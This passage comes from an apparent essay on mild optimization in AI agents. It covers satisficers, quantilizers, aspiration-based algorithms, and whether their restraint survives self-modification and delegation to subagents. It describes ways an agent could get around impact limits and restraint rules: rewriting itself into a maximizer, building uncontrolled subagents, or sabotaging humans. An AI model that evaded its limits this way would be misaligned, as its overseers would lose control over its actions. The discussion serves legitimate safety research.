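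The second bound doesn't make the agent stable either. In another of Armstrong's examples, an agent wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. It has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10, but one of them will be removed at random before it chooses. It could decide in advance to choose in a circle, taking 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. Each remaining pair is equally likely, so this averages 5. Any policy that ranks the three actions in a fixed order averages less than 4 or more than 6. For example, always taking the action worth more averages (5 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 8.3.

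This agent can keep its original rule, because it can also wait to see which actions remain, take the one worth 5 if it is available, and otherwise toss a coin between those worth 0 and 10. But suppose the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11. If the 11 is removed, an agent that waits has no option within its bounds, whereas the circular plan, fixed in advance, averages 5 across the possible removals. The agent then has a reason to give itself circular preferences. Armstrong calls the design "highly unstable" and expects it to turn quickly into something else, though usually not a maximizer.

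### Why people settle

People settle for good enough every day, and most show no sign of turning into maximizers. Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, explains why settling makes sense. He treats satisficing as a rule for when to stop looking. A satisficer in a cafeteria takes the first meal that is tasty and nutritious enough, while an optimizer keeps looking until the line ends or time runs out.

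A more sophisticated optimizer also considers the time and other resources that searching uses. She stops when the chance of finding something better, multiplied by the gain from finding it, is less than the value of the resources she would use to keep looking. She and the satisficer may stop at the same dish, but she needs to know much more than the satisficer does. Schmidtz points out that trying to find the perfect moment to stop comparing toothpastes can waste as much time as looking for the perfect toothpaste.

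Schmidtz's main example is buying a house. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told him about listing the features he wanted and resolving to buy the first house with 85% of them. The first house Rosenberg saw had 85%, so he bought it and stayed. Schmidtz thinks this can be rational because a buyer has other things to do with her life. She settles for a satisfactory house, a *local* goal, so that her life as a whole can go as well as possible, which is her *global* goal.

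She may also revise her threshold. If she finds a satisfactory house within five minutes, she may decide she was too pessimistic and look for a better one, and if she finds nothing for two weeks, she may lower her standards. Human satisficers thus change their own decision rules quite freely for the sake of goals they keep.

Schmidtz concludes that satisficing can have only instrumental value. Suppose a seller receives two satisfactory offers at once, one for $200,000 and one for $210,000, and prefers the larger. She can't justify taking the smaller by saying that it is satisfactory, since the larger is satisfactory too. Settling wouldn't save her any time either, because she already has both offers.

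If Schmidtz is right, a person's satisficing lasts as long as finding something better isn't worth what she would have to give up to look for it. The climber may settle for the first decent route because she wants to spend the evening with her family, and she would refuse to become a maximizer who spent all winter comparing routes. But if someone offered her a planner that instantly found the surest way up, without sacrificing anything else she cared about, she would have no reason to decline it. An artificial agent that can compare plans with very little time and effort may be in this position much more often than a person.

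Being able to compare options easily doesn't help if there is no best option. Schmidtz borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal has a bottle of wine that improves so fast that it is always better to wait another day. An immortal who insisted on the best day would never drink it. He does better to pick a day, such as New Year's Eve. Even an agent that could calculate perfectly would have to settle in the same way.

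In *How to think about satisficing*, Tucker (2016) asks whether anyone could reasonably settle for less without such a reason. He imagines two people who know all their options and how they rank. Mary wants as much of some good as she can get, but takes less because something else matters to her, such as another person's rights. Tucker calls this *motivated submaximization*. Suzy takes less because she only wants enough of the good, and she doesn't want that as a means to anything else. Only Suzy is a satisficer in Tucker's sense. He argues that philosophers who claim to defend satisficing have nearly always defended people like Mary, and that there are so far no good arguments for choosing as Suzy does.

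Tucker also thinks the main objections to Suzy fail. One is that a better option always gives her a reason to choose it, so she needs an opposing reason to choose anything else. This is roughly Schmidtz's complaint about the seller. Tucker replies that a reason can permit a choice without requiring it. If Suzy can have either nine million units of well-being or nine million and one, the extra unit may make it reasonable to take the larger amount without making it unreasonable to take the smaller.

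Even if Tucker is right, Suzy's attitude isn't stable. If she is permitted to choose an option because it is better, she is presumably also permitted to become someone who always chooses the better option. She is in the same position as the agent with a threshold. Mary's attitude is more stable, because she has a reason to refuse a rewrite that would make her violate people's rights.

Schmidtz allows that a person might want moderation itself, not just moderate amounts of other things. A climber who wanted to live moderately would have a reason to refuse both the all-winter search and the rewrite that would make her carry it out. The argument for goal preservation would apply to her because moderation would be part of her goal, not just part of how she chooses.

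## Can a decision rule be restrained and still preserve itself?

A satisficer can become a maximizer, so satisficing won't reliably keep a climber from taking a helicopter. Another decision rule might, and Arbital's *Other-izing* calls the search for one the "other-izer" problem. According to the article, the rule should be something other than maximizing, suit an agent with limited computing power, and be at least reflectively consistent and preferably reflectively stable. Ideally, it would also include a stable setting for how hard the agent optimizes.

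A limited agent can't calculate the expected utility of every possible action, so strict maximizing doesn't suit it. A threshold for expected utility is easier to apply but can be wasteful. If the threshold is 0.95 and the agent has a plan worth 0.98, it can still meet the threshold by following the plan 97% of the time and doing something worthless the other 3%, since 0.97 × 0.98 is just above 0.95.

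A third rule is the *meliorizer*, which has a current plan and replaces it only with a plan of higher expected utility. A meliorizing climber who intends to walk, with a 0.6 chance of success, switches as soon as she thinks of taking the helicopter, which has a 0.99 chance. Arbital says that a meliorizer can approve of becoming another meliorizer, so the rule is reflectively consistent. But becoming a maximizer may have even higher expected utility, in which case a meliorizer would approve of that too.

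### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015. It needs a utility function, a fraction *q*, and a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each action in ordinary conduct, such as what people usually do. It then chooses in three steps:

1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. Starting from the top, it keeps actions until their base probabilities add up to *q*.
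3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If *q* is 1, the quantilizer simply imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks towards 0, it comes closer to a maximizer.

Suppose a logbook at the foot of the mountain records the plans of a hundred past visitors, all different, and our climber treats each plan as equally typical. With *q* = 0.1, she ranks the plans by their chance of success and picks one of the top ten at random. The plan most likely to succeed came from a visitor who emptied the rescue hut of its supplies. A maximizer would follow that plan every time, the quantilizing climber follows it one time in ten, and someone choosing at random from all hundred plans would follow it one time in a hundred.

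The same arithmetic holds in general. Let *p*(*a*) be the base probability of an action and *P*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer divides the probability of each action it keeps by *q* and gives the rest zero, so *P*(*a*) ≤ *p*(*a*)/*q*. Now let *c*(*a*) be any cost, never negative, that the utility function leaves out. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

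Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *p*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The expected harm from the quantilizer is therefore at most 1/*q* times that from the base distribution. With *q* = 0.1, the expected harm from our climber is at most ten times that from an ordinary visitor.

The guarantee holds even if nobody knows what the cost is. This appealed to Taylor, whose abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) imagines a maximizer that is tasked with making money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor also showed that no rule with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility. A hidden cost might fall on a single action, so any rule that gives the guarantee for every possible cost must respect the cap on each action's probability. Quantilizing gets the most expected utility under that cap by giving the best actions as much probability as it allows.

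However, the guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, notes that the original theorems treat whatever the utility function leaves out purely as a cost, and asks when that is reasonable. Suppose ninety of the hundred visitors told the warden where they were going, and the ten best plans all skip this to save time. If failing to tell the warden counts as a cost, its rate among ordinary visitors is 10%. The bound allows ten times that rate, or 100%, so the climber could never tell the warden and still stay within it.

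The rule also doesn't penalize flying by helicopter. If one visitor in a hundred flew, and flying is the surest plan, the climber flies one time in ten. If ten in a hundred flew, she always flies. She would seem to prefer walking only on mountains where hardly anyone flies.

### Quantilizing as cautious maximizing

A self-modifying agent seems likely to stop choosing actions at random. Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher, explains why in *infrafunctions and robust optimization*. Under an ordinary utility function, a lottery over actions is optimal only if every action in it is optimal. An agent that sometimes draws a worse action therefore has an incentive to rewrite itself so that it always picks an optimal one.

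Diffractor's solution changes what the agent maximizes. The agent suspects that its utility function *U* is a corrupted copy of the true one, *V*. All it believes about *V* is that it differs from *U* by at most a small amount ε on average, weighting each action by its base probability. The agent then chooses whatever does best under the worst *V* that fits this belief. An adversary choosing that *V* could lower the utility of a rare action further than that of a common one, because rare actions count less toward the average.

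Let ε be 0.005 for the climber with the logbook. Each plan has a base probability of 1/100, so the adversary can use the whole budget on one plan and lower its value by 0.5. Suppose the best plan succeeds with probability 0.99, the ten best average 0.8, and all hundred average 0.5.

| What the climber does | Expected utility if *U* is right | Expected utility in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the surest plan | 0.99 | 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 |
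| Picks at random from the ten best | 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 |
| Picks at random from all hundred | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.005 = 0.495 |

Of these three, picking from the ten best is the safest, because an adversary who spoils one plan hits the one she picks only a tenth of the time. Diffractor credits Taylor and the researcher Vanessa Kosoy with the general result that quantilizing is the best response to this kind of doubt. On this reading, a quantilizer is a maximizer of the worst case, and it chooses at random because a predictable choice would be easier to spoil.

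How cautious the agent is depends on how it thinks *U* might be wrong. If ε were 0.0005, the surest plan would have a worst case of 0.94 and the ten best would average about 0.8, so the climber would take the surest plan. She would also take it if she believed *U* might be wrong by up to ε about every plan. The adversary could then do no more than lower every plan's score by ε, which would leave their order unchanged. Diffractor proves that assumptions between these two kinds of doubt lead to rules between quantilizing and maximizing. Such rules are at least a candidate for the setting Arbital wanted.

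### Would a quantilizer become a maximizer?

According to Arbital, the important thing about a quantilizer is that it "isn't just as happy to rewrite itself as a maximizer". For a quantilizer with an ordinary utility function, this is true of what it is likely to choose but not of what it prefers. If becoming a maximizer would get the climber to more summits, she ranks that rewrite at or near the top. She is still unlikely to choose it, because it is rare in the base distribution.

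Suppose a quantilizer's base distribution gives a probability of one in a million to rewriting itself as a maximizer, and *q* is 0.01. The quantilizer then chooses the rewrite with probability at most 0.000001/0.01, or 1 in 10,000. A satisficer's threshold sets no such limit. But the quantilizer's risk accumulates over many choices, because a maximizer is unlikely to change back. If it makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of the rewrite, the chance of at least one rewrite is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%.

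| *q* | Highest chance of the rewrite in one choice | Chance of at least one in 10,000 choices at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1% |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | about 63% |
| 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | more than 99.9% |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 100% |

The agent in the first row only imitates ordinary conduct, so some of the risk comes from the base distribution itself. The lower rows support a complaint in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that lowering *q* seems to improve an agent's performance while the risk grows, possibly until the agent suddenly fails. Someone who lowers *q* from 0.1 to 0.01 will mostly see a climber pick better routes.

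This argument depends on the rewrite's base probability of one in a million. In the discussion under Diffractor's post, one commenter suggests using a model of human behavior in some limited setting as the base distribution. People aren't quantilizers, so they never do anything that amounts to ceasing to be one. The rewrite then has a base probability of zero, so the agent never chooses it. However, the agent also never does anything else that people don't do.

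Another commenter expects a broad base distribution to have the opposite problem. If it covers all sorts of simple policies, many of the most successful will work by creating a powerful optimizer. These may make up most of the top fraction that a quantilizer samples from, in which case it will usually pick one. The commenter also doubts that anyone could show a base distribution was safe without running it many times, including its most dangerous behavior.

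The cautious maximizer, by contrast, has a reason to refuse to rewrite itself. Diffractor proves that, judged from the start, the maximizer never does better by rewriting itself to pursue another goal than by keeping its own goal and updating it in a particular way. Some rewrites may do equally well, so the proof doesn't guarantee strict stability.

The agent is guarding against a set of possible utility functions, and its unusual update lets it worry less about any that it would have satisfied had events gone differently. For example, if the climber's plan for fine weather already includes restocking the rescue hut, she can pay less attention to the hut when it rains. To do this, she has to keep track of what she would have done in fine weather, much like an updateless agent. Diffractor regards this as undesirable.

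The commenter who worried about broad distributions also thinks that Diffractor's proof puts most of the difficulty into the assumption about ε. If *U* is that accurate across the base distribution, policies that create harmful optimizers must be very rare in it, and an ordinary quantilizer that chose its policy once would also be safe. This seems right about the danger, but the two quantilizers still differ in motive, because the ordinary one ranks a rewrite highly when *U* scores it highly, while the cautious one ranks it low because nobody has tried it often enough to trust it.

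The same commenter points out that an agent with this kind of caution has an incentive to stop humans from causing the unfamiliar histories it fears, just as a climber who distrusted any mountain with a new cable car might sabotage the cable car.

### Choosing one action or a whole policy

Sally, the satisficer on the game show, could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a complete policy in advance. A quantilizer can also do this, by ranking whole policies and picking from the best fraction *q* of them, but this doesn't prevent the simple rewrite. Over 10,000 choices, ordinary conduct includes at least one such rewrite about 1% of the time. If the policies that include a rewrite are also the most successful, they make up nearly all of the top 1%, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks one of them more than 99% of the time.

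Choosing a whole policy does help when the harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose the climber can become a maximizer only by downloading a program one day and installing it the next. In ordinary conduct, each step independently has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, so the chance of both is one in 10^12. If she quantilizes each day separately with *q* = 0.01, each step can become up to 100 times as likely, which makes the pair up to 10,000 times as likely. Quantilizing the two days as one policy with the same *q* makes the pair at most 100 times as likely.

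Taylor gives a simple case in which this protection reduces utility. In each of two games, a player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility, and the base distribution is uniform. With *q* = 1/8, a player who treats the games separately names two numbers above 0.875, and their sum averages 1.875. A player who treats them as one game names any pair that adds up to at least 1.5, and the sum averages about 1.67. The first player gets more utility, but can also cause up to 64 times the expected harm of the base distribution if the harm falls only on pairs of very high numbers, while the second can cause at most 8 times.

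Taylor warns against assuming that costs simply add up from one choice to the next. If they did, quantilizing each choice separately would keep the original bound. Suppose a program buys or sells one share every minute, while another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and, after a million trades, runs the result as software. No single trade is unusual, since ordinary conduct would include it half the time, but one particular sequence of trades spells out a dangerous AI. Quantilizing each trade separately would produce that sequence only by an extraordinary accident, but a rule that limited only the cost of each trade would permit it.

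A limited agent can't rank every policy for the rest of its life, so it will have to decide a few steps at a time. The other-izer problem is to find a rule that such an agent can use, and only the weaker bound survives when the agent chooses this way.

### Quantilizing the choice of a quantilizer

If nobody knows a safe base distribution, an agent might learn one by searching among possible distributions. But a search that optimizes hard could find one that only looks safe. Abram Demski suggested in 2018 that the agent quantilize this search as well. That requires a base distribution over base distributions, which the agent also has to learn, and so on.

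Demski gives a more formal version in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. The procedure selects among question-answering systems, each of which can propose a safe distribution, judge how good other systems are, and solve whatever problem people want solved. People supply the first distribution and the first standard for judging systems. Quantilizing with these produces a better collection of systems. Each later round draws two systems independently from the latest collection, takes a distribution from one and a standard from the other, and quantilizes again, so no system judges itself. The process ends when another round makes no difference.

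This resembles an agent repeatedly rewriting itself under a mild rule, which Demski doubts is safe. If a catastrophe has probability *c* in the safe distribution, one round of quantilizing raises it to at most *c*/*q*. Each further round starts from the resulting distribution, so it can divide the limit by *q* again. If *c* is one in a million and *q* is 0.01, the limit is 1 in 10,000 after one round and 1 in 100 after two, and there is no limit after three.

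The risk might not grow like this, because later systems might be better at spotting catastrophes. Demski suggests requiring each system to have, say, half the risk of the one before. If the first round carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 and every later round halved it, the total could never exceed 2 in 10,000. However, an earlier system estimates the risk of each new one, and one bad estimate could ruin all the rounds after it.

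Randomness also causes problems here. Drawing at random protects the agent from its own errors in a single choice, but in a chain of choices, one unlucky draw can set a poor standard for the next round, which then selects for the wrong thing. Demski thinks many value systems may be as coherent as the intended one, and that the probability of landing on one of them could exceed *q*. Catastrophes would then be common enough to fill the top fraction.

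A possible remedy is to sample only systems that are close to the current one and stop when no clear improvement is available. But a small change can have large effects later. A system might keep its values and change only its standard for judging successors, so that the next round reverses those values. Demski still sees some hope for the scheme, but now suspects that quantilizers are the wrong starting point.

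### Aiming for a range

Armstrong's agent with an upper and a lower bound avoided forecasts, because good or bad news would push its chance of success out of bounds. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that avoids this problem by letting the bounds move with the news. Its user states an *aspiration*, a range of acceptable values for the expected total of some quantity. The agent treats the quantity as a description of the result, not as something to increase.

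The algorithm first works out what is feasible. For one quantity, this is the interval between the lowest and highest expected totals that any policy could achieve. Suppose the climber wants a chance of reaching the summit between 0.5 and 0.7, and considers a route along a ridge. If she takes it, her chance could be anywhere from 0, if she later turns back, to 0.8, depending on what she does next. Her aspiration fits inside this interval, so she can take the ridge.

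She then passes the aspiration on to whatever state she reaches next. Suppose the weather is equally likely to turn good or bad. Her feasible interval will be 0 to 1 in good weather and 0 to 0.6 in bad, which average to the original 0 to 0.8. Her aspiration was 0.5 to 0.7, and its middle, 0.6, was three-quarters of the way up the old interval. She finds the same point in each new interval, 0.75 in good weather and 0.45 in bad, and puts a range of the original width around it. She now aims for 0.65 to 0.85 in good weather and 0.35 to 0.55 in bad. These average to her original range, so learning the weather doesn't change what she aims for on average. If a new range didn't fit inside its feasible interval, she would shrink it until it did.

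When an action she likes would take her out of range, she can mix it with one that errs in the opposite direction. The algorithm gives her preferred action as much probability as the range allows. For example, she can balance flying against staying at home and fly about 71% of the time, since 0.71 × 0.99 is about 0.7. Armstrong's agent with two bounds had the same weakness. Dima and colleagues let the agent use other criteria to pick its preferred action, such as staying close to a default policy or avoiding states from which it could cause great disorder, but they advise against maximizing those criteria too.

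The algorithm can also make a satisficer milder. Suppose the climber's best option is the ridge, which gives her a 0.8 chance of reaching the top, and she only wants a chance of at least 0.5. Her range then runs from 0.5 to 0.8, which includes the best option. If the weather turns good, the same procedure gives her a range from about 0.66 to 0.96. This excludes her new best option, a plan that is certain to reach the top. A satisficer that follows this algorithm may therefore maximize in fewer situations over time.

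Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will always fulfill a feasible aspiration in expectation. They assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent never returns to a state it has left, and that it knows the probability of every transition. They suggest learning the intervals for more complicated worlds, and report encouraging results from preliminary experiments with a single quantity.

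The proof is about expected totals, and the model doesn't represent self-modification separately. If we add rewriting herself to the climber's list of actions, the algorithm treats it like any other action. She can approve of a successor with the same aspiration, because it would fulfill that aspiration, so the rule is reflectively consistent. She can't choose with certainty to become a maximizer, because that has the same expected result as taking the helicopter. But she could become one with 71% probability and otherwise stay at home, so the rule isn't reflectively stable.

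Adding a second quantity to the climber's aspirations would close this gap. Dima and colleagues allow aspirations about the probability of particular events, so she could aim for a chance of between 0.5 and 0.7 of reaching the summit and a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 of ever becoming a maximizer. That limit would apply to the whole expedition, however many choices she made, whereas the quantilizer's limit applied to each choice and let the risk build up to 63%. Her limit would hold only if she could use her model of the world to identify every kind of rewrite that amounted to becoming a maximizer.

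### What restraint costs

The quantilizing climber in the table gave up a 0.99 chance of success for an average of 0.8, a loss that developers of real systems might not accept. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) do not expect either satisficers or quantilizers to be "a cost-effective safety mitigation", because such rules restrict an agent's planning everywhere, including where hard optimization would be harmless.

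Shah and colleagues are more hopeful about agents that optimize under deliberate uncertainty, for example by preparing for the world in which they would have the most to regret. These methods also have drawbacks in their purest form, but Shah and colleagues think researchers may be able to reduce them and keep the benefit. This seems inconsistent with their verdict on quantilizers, since Diffractor's result makes quantilizing a case of planning for the worst under uncertainty. It also suggests an answer to their objection. An agent could doubt its utility function more in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones, and so hold back only where it had reason to.

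Shah and colleagues also discuss training that rewards an agent only for short-term results and for an overseer's approval of its longer plans. They remark that most of the methods they consider for limiting optimization remain untested in frontier systems, and this one is the notable exception. Their low estimate of quantilizers is therefore a prediction, and they ask for more experiments to measure the trade-off.

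*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that general-purpose systems need a principled limit on optimization. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable when people push hard on it. The paper argues that training never makes a system satisfy its objective perfectly, and that under strong optimization the results can become worse for the developer without limit while the measured score keeps rising. If that is right, some of the performance that a quantilizer gives up was never worth having. This is a reason for restraint, but it doesn't establish how much useful performance is lost. A company that could see the missing 19 percentage points, but not the harm that restraint prevented, might still choose the maximizer.

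### Having restraint and valuing it

We can test whether these agents value their restraint by supposing that someone proves to them that their utility functions are exactly right.

The ordinary quantilizer draws plans at random and has no reason to prefer the plan it drew to the one it ranks highest. Schmidtz's seller with two satisfactory offers is in the same position. The quantilizer's restraint comes entirely from its procedure, so if an engineer replaced that procedure with a maximizer, nothing the quantilizer values would be worse off.

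The cautious maximizer holds back because the top plan might be a mistake. When the proof rules that out, it starts maximizing. It resembles the walker who avoids helicopters because flying frightens her. She is sincere and may walk all her life, but she would board an aircraft she trusted. Diffractor's agent is stable only because no evidence can remove its doubt. An agent that could learn more about its own goals would become less restrained as it learned.

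The proof makes no difference to an agent with an aspiration, since it isn't trying to get more. It is closer to Tucker's Suzy, who only wants enough. It values a result within a certain range and will take a restrained or an extreme route to it, whichever comes up. It has a reason to refuse a rewrite that would leave its results in range only if someone writes a limit on rewriting into the aspiration. The limit is then part of its goal, as walking is part of the goal of the climber who turns down the pill.

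A golfer would pass the same test for a different reason. She already knows that using her hand would be more accurate than using a club, but she uses the club because she wants to play golf. An agent that only draws at random, doubts its goals or aims for a range has no such reason to hold back.

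## Does the restriction extend to helpers and successors?

A golfer who uses a club because she wants to play golf has a reason not to carry the ball to the hole herself. She might still let a caddie carry it, or build a machine to do so. Similarly, an agent can follow a rule about its own means and still have something it hires or makes use the means the rule forbids.

Suppose our climber wants a flag on the summit. She has a 0.6 chance of getting it there on foot, and a helicopter pilot has a 0.99 chance. Her rule against flying could take three forms:

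- A *personal rule*: "I go up on foot."
- A *general rule*: "Whoever goes up goes on foot."
- A *causal rule*: "Nothing I set in motion goes up by air."

### What each rule permits

The personal rule covers only her own movements, so she can pay the pilot or build a drone to carry the flag without leaving the ground herself.

The general rule gives her a reason to want as few flights as possible, whoever makes them. It counts against using either the pilot or the drone, although a carrying machine with legs might count as going on foot. But the rule gives her no reason to make the trip herself, so if a stronger friend has a 0.8 chance of succeeding on foot, she should hand over the flag. It also gives her a reason to prevent strangers' flights, for example by draining the fuel from another visitor's helicopter. If she could fly up once and dismantle a landing pad that would otherwise bring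 a hundred flights, she should fly.

The causal rule excludes the pilot and the drone but doesn't restrict what strangers do. However, a person's actions can have many effects. Suppose she sells her map of the mountain to ten people, and each has an independent 1 in 100 chance of using it to plan a flight. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. She can't sell maps if her rule allows no risk, and if it allows some, she has to set a limit and keep track of the total risk.

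| Rule | Hiring a pilot or building a drone | Becoming an agent that would fly | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Allowed | Allowed, unless the new agent is still "I" | The forbidden result remains easy to get |
| General | Excluded, unless it prevents more flights | Excluded, unless it prevents more flights | She has to police everyone |
| Causal | Excluded | Excluded | She has to trace everything she causes |

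### Armstrong's subagent problem

AI researchers call a helper that an agent creates a *subagent*. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong describes how subagents defeat limits that work like the personal rule. A machine told to achieve something using only a certain number of computer cycles can spend those cycles building a second machine with the same goal and no limit. A limit on energy fails in the same way. Even a machine with the goal of turning itself off when it finishes has no reason to ensure that its subagents turn off too.

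The designer might respond by forbidding subagents, but Armstrong thinks the word is almost impossible to define. He asks whether it covers a corporation, an employee, or a pile of rocks with water running through it, which could be a work of art or a slow computer. His best attempt defines a subagent as something that plans and reacts to events. But a machine under this ban would build helpers that didn't react in whatever way the definition specified.

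In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), Armstrong tries to measure how much thinking a helper does. An agent wants a paperclip that is behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door seals the others. Before falling asleep, the agent leaves a robot to open a door. A few seconds after the agent falls asleep, someone will announce the correct door. A robot that picks at random has a 1% chance of finding the paperclip, and one that listens to the announcement has a 100% chance, so the difference in their success rates reveals how much more the second robot thinks.

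Armstrong then adds a guard. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, one with a cannon has to aim, and one with no weapon has to talk its way past. How much thinking the robot needs therefore depends on its tools as well as the task. He hopes to build a scale from such cases, but suspects the attempt will fail.

Even a definition might not be enough. In *Corrigibility thoughts I* (2017), Armstrong imagines a machine that invests in a paperclip company. It can buy the shares and give up its power to trade them, or give its money to a helper that will only ever pursue paperclips. The two choices are equivalent, and he notes that in most toy models one can replace a set of options with a choice of subagents. Likewise, a climber who may not hire a pilot could program an autopilot and give up control of it. A rule against helpers therefore has to cover irrevocable plans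 too.

Another approach is to limit an agent's power. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) tests this with a robot whose goal is to press a blue button. The robot loses points if it moves somewhere from which it could reach a red button faster than it could at the start, so it would have to take a long corridor to avoid the penalty on its own. Instead, it builds a second robot and sends it down a short corridor that passes close to the red button. This avoids the penalty, which depends on how soon the first robot could get the red button pressed, because the first robot hasn't moved.

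This works only if the first robot gives up control of the second. If it could tell the second robot to go south and be obeyed, it would have gained the power to get the red button pressed quickly. The limit therefore rewards a robot for giving up control of its helper. Similarly, a climber who took responsibility only for pilots under her command could get around her rule by hiring one who ignored her instructions.

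Armstrong argues against also counting what the second robot *could* do. That robot might be no more than a boulder rolling down the corridor, and it makes little sense to ask what would happen if a boulder decided to turn south. A robot with a fixed program can't turn south either. He finds that subagents don't defeat every limit of this kind. A penalty for having too little power still works, because a robot loses points if it gives up its own power to a helper it can't control.

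One reader of the post compares the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, which depends on the son's age and many other things. The reader expects a robust limit to need a lot of detail about the agent's surroundings. Another reader disagrees, saying that responsibility is a distraction and that simple measures already work in complex environments. That may be true of measuring an agent's impact, but the causal rule does depend on responsibility, so the climber has to decide whether someone who buys her map is more like her pilot or more like a stranger.

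### Counting only mild successors as mild

Helpers raise the same problem for an agent that is supposed to optimize mildly. Arbital points out that even installing a thermostat forces one part of the world to stay at a particular temperature. If that doesn't count as adding optimization, an agent could add a great deal of it without building anything as sophisticated as another agent. A plan that takes little effort is also not necessarily mild. An advanced but lazy agent might build a second AI that optimizes as hard as it can, because that is easier than doing the job itself. This is like a satisficer rewriting itself as a maximizer, except that the maximizer is a separate machine.

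Arbital suggests giving mildness a degree, θ. Building a successor that optimizes harder than θ wouldn't count as a θ-mild solution, but building another θ-mild agent could. The limit would also apply to any optimizers the agent created as a side effect. Some of these might be inside the agent itself, because an agent may start up intelligent subsystems while reasoning, as *Embedded Agency* notes.

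The proposal is hard to state precisely, partly because many mild helpers can add up to something that isn't mild. As a crude stand-in for θ, suppose each planner may spend ten hours planning a climb and may hire ten more planners with the same limit. After three rounds of hiring, there are 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 planners, who can spend 11,110 hours planning the climb without any of them breaking the rule. The limit has to apply to the total, so the agent must trace everything it causes, as under the causal rule.

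Hours are also a poor measure, because one planner may search far harder than another in the same time. An adequate measure would have to work sensibly for thermostats, companies and AI systems, and the agent would have to apply it to a successor that might be smarter than itself. Arbital treats reasoning about a smarter future self as a separate problem, called Vingean reflection.

Arbital's article says that these problems seem hard to produce in current machine learning systems, but delegation has since become routine. Willison (2025) describes language-model agents that start a sub-agent to solve a single problem and report back. In October 2025, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code explored code with a sub-agent that ran on Haiku 4.5. This model is smaller than the tool's default, so it is not the harder optimizer that Arbital's article warns about. But these sub-agents start with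 a fresh context, so if a user has told only the main agent to avoid some method, the sub-agent may not receive the instruction unless the main agent passes it on.

### Why forbid an act instead of minimizing it?

The personal rule forbids the climber from flying up to dismantle the landing pad, even though her one flight would prevent a hundred. Moral philosophers have long argued about rules like this. They call an aim *agent-relative* if it gives each person a different goal, such as that she herself doesn't fly, and *agent-neutral* if it gives everyone the same goal, such as keeping the total number of flights low.

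Nozick defended agent-relative rules about killing, which he called side constraints. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, A may not kill B even if that is the only way to stop W from killing X, Y and Z. The alternative, which Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights", aims to minimize violations. LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* explains that it could permit punishing someone known to be innocent to calm a mob that would otherwise violate more rights. Nozick objected that B has only one life and gets nothing in return for losing it. This objection doesn't support a rule against picking up a golf ball, since doing so sacrifices nobody.

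In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, Scheffler (1985) finds such rules puzzling and asks how, if an act is objectionable, it can be wrong to minimize how often people do it. Philippa Foot had answered that when justice forbids an act, it makes no clear sense to say that the act would lead to a better state of affairs. Scheffler replies that the puzzle doesn't depend on the phrase "better state of affairs", because one can count the violations and ask why more should be preferable to fewer.

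Scheffler thinks the puzzle comes from an ordinary idea of rationality, that someone who accepts a goal should choose whatever achieves it better. An egoist avoids the puzzle because she wants her own advantage and doesn't care how many other people get theirs, so she isn't failing to promote any goal she accepts. He argues that common-sense morality can't avoid the puzzle this way, because it has to explain why people shouldn't kill when killing would suit them, and its explanation relies on the thought that killings are bad whoever commits them.

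The golfer can avoid this problem the same way the egoist does. She wants to play her own round, and sees nothing bad in a ball reaching a hole by hand. She wouldn't mind if a groundskeeper dropped one in. She can therefore refuse to carry her ball even if carrying it would somehow stop five other golfers from carrying theirs.

Some golfers also have the agent-neutral aim that there be less cheating in general. Such a golfer might spoil her round to expose five cheats, but that would be an ordinary choice between two things she wants. Scheffler doubts that morality can be defended as a choice between two aims, because the personal aim of not killing seems to depend on killing being bad in general. The golfer's wish to play doesn't depend on any general objection to carrying balls.

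### Someone else's win

The problem of helpers is therefore easy to solve in games. If the golfer sends a professional to play in her place, she doesn't win even if the professional does. Her lusory goal includes her own part in the game, so delegating it makes no more sense than sending someone to enjoy a concert for her. A striving player has the same reason to refuse, since the professional would do the struggling. Only a player who wants something separable from playing, such as the prize money, has a reason to send a substitute.

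The climber's choice depends on whether going on foot is only a rule she follows or part of what she wants. If she gives a flag on the summit a value of 10 however it gets there, hiring the pilot is worth 9.9 and walking is worth 6. A rule that covers only her own actions allows her to hire him, so she does. But if she gives the 10 only to carrying the flag up on foot herself, the pilot's flight is worth nothing to her, and she can turn him down without a definition of "subagent" and walk.

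Most activities lack this answer because people want the result. Suits's man of principle, who won't shoot Professor Threat, still wants Professor Snooze to live. If a bystander is willing to shoot, the man's rule must specify whether he may hand over the pistol. A similar question arises for Arbital's painting machine, since a car is just as pink if another machine paints it.

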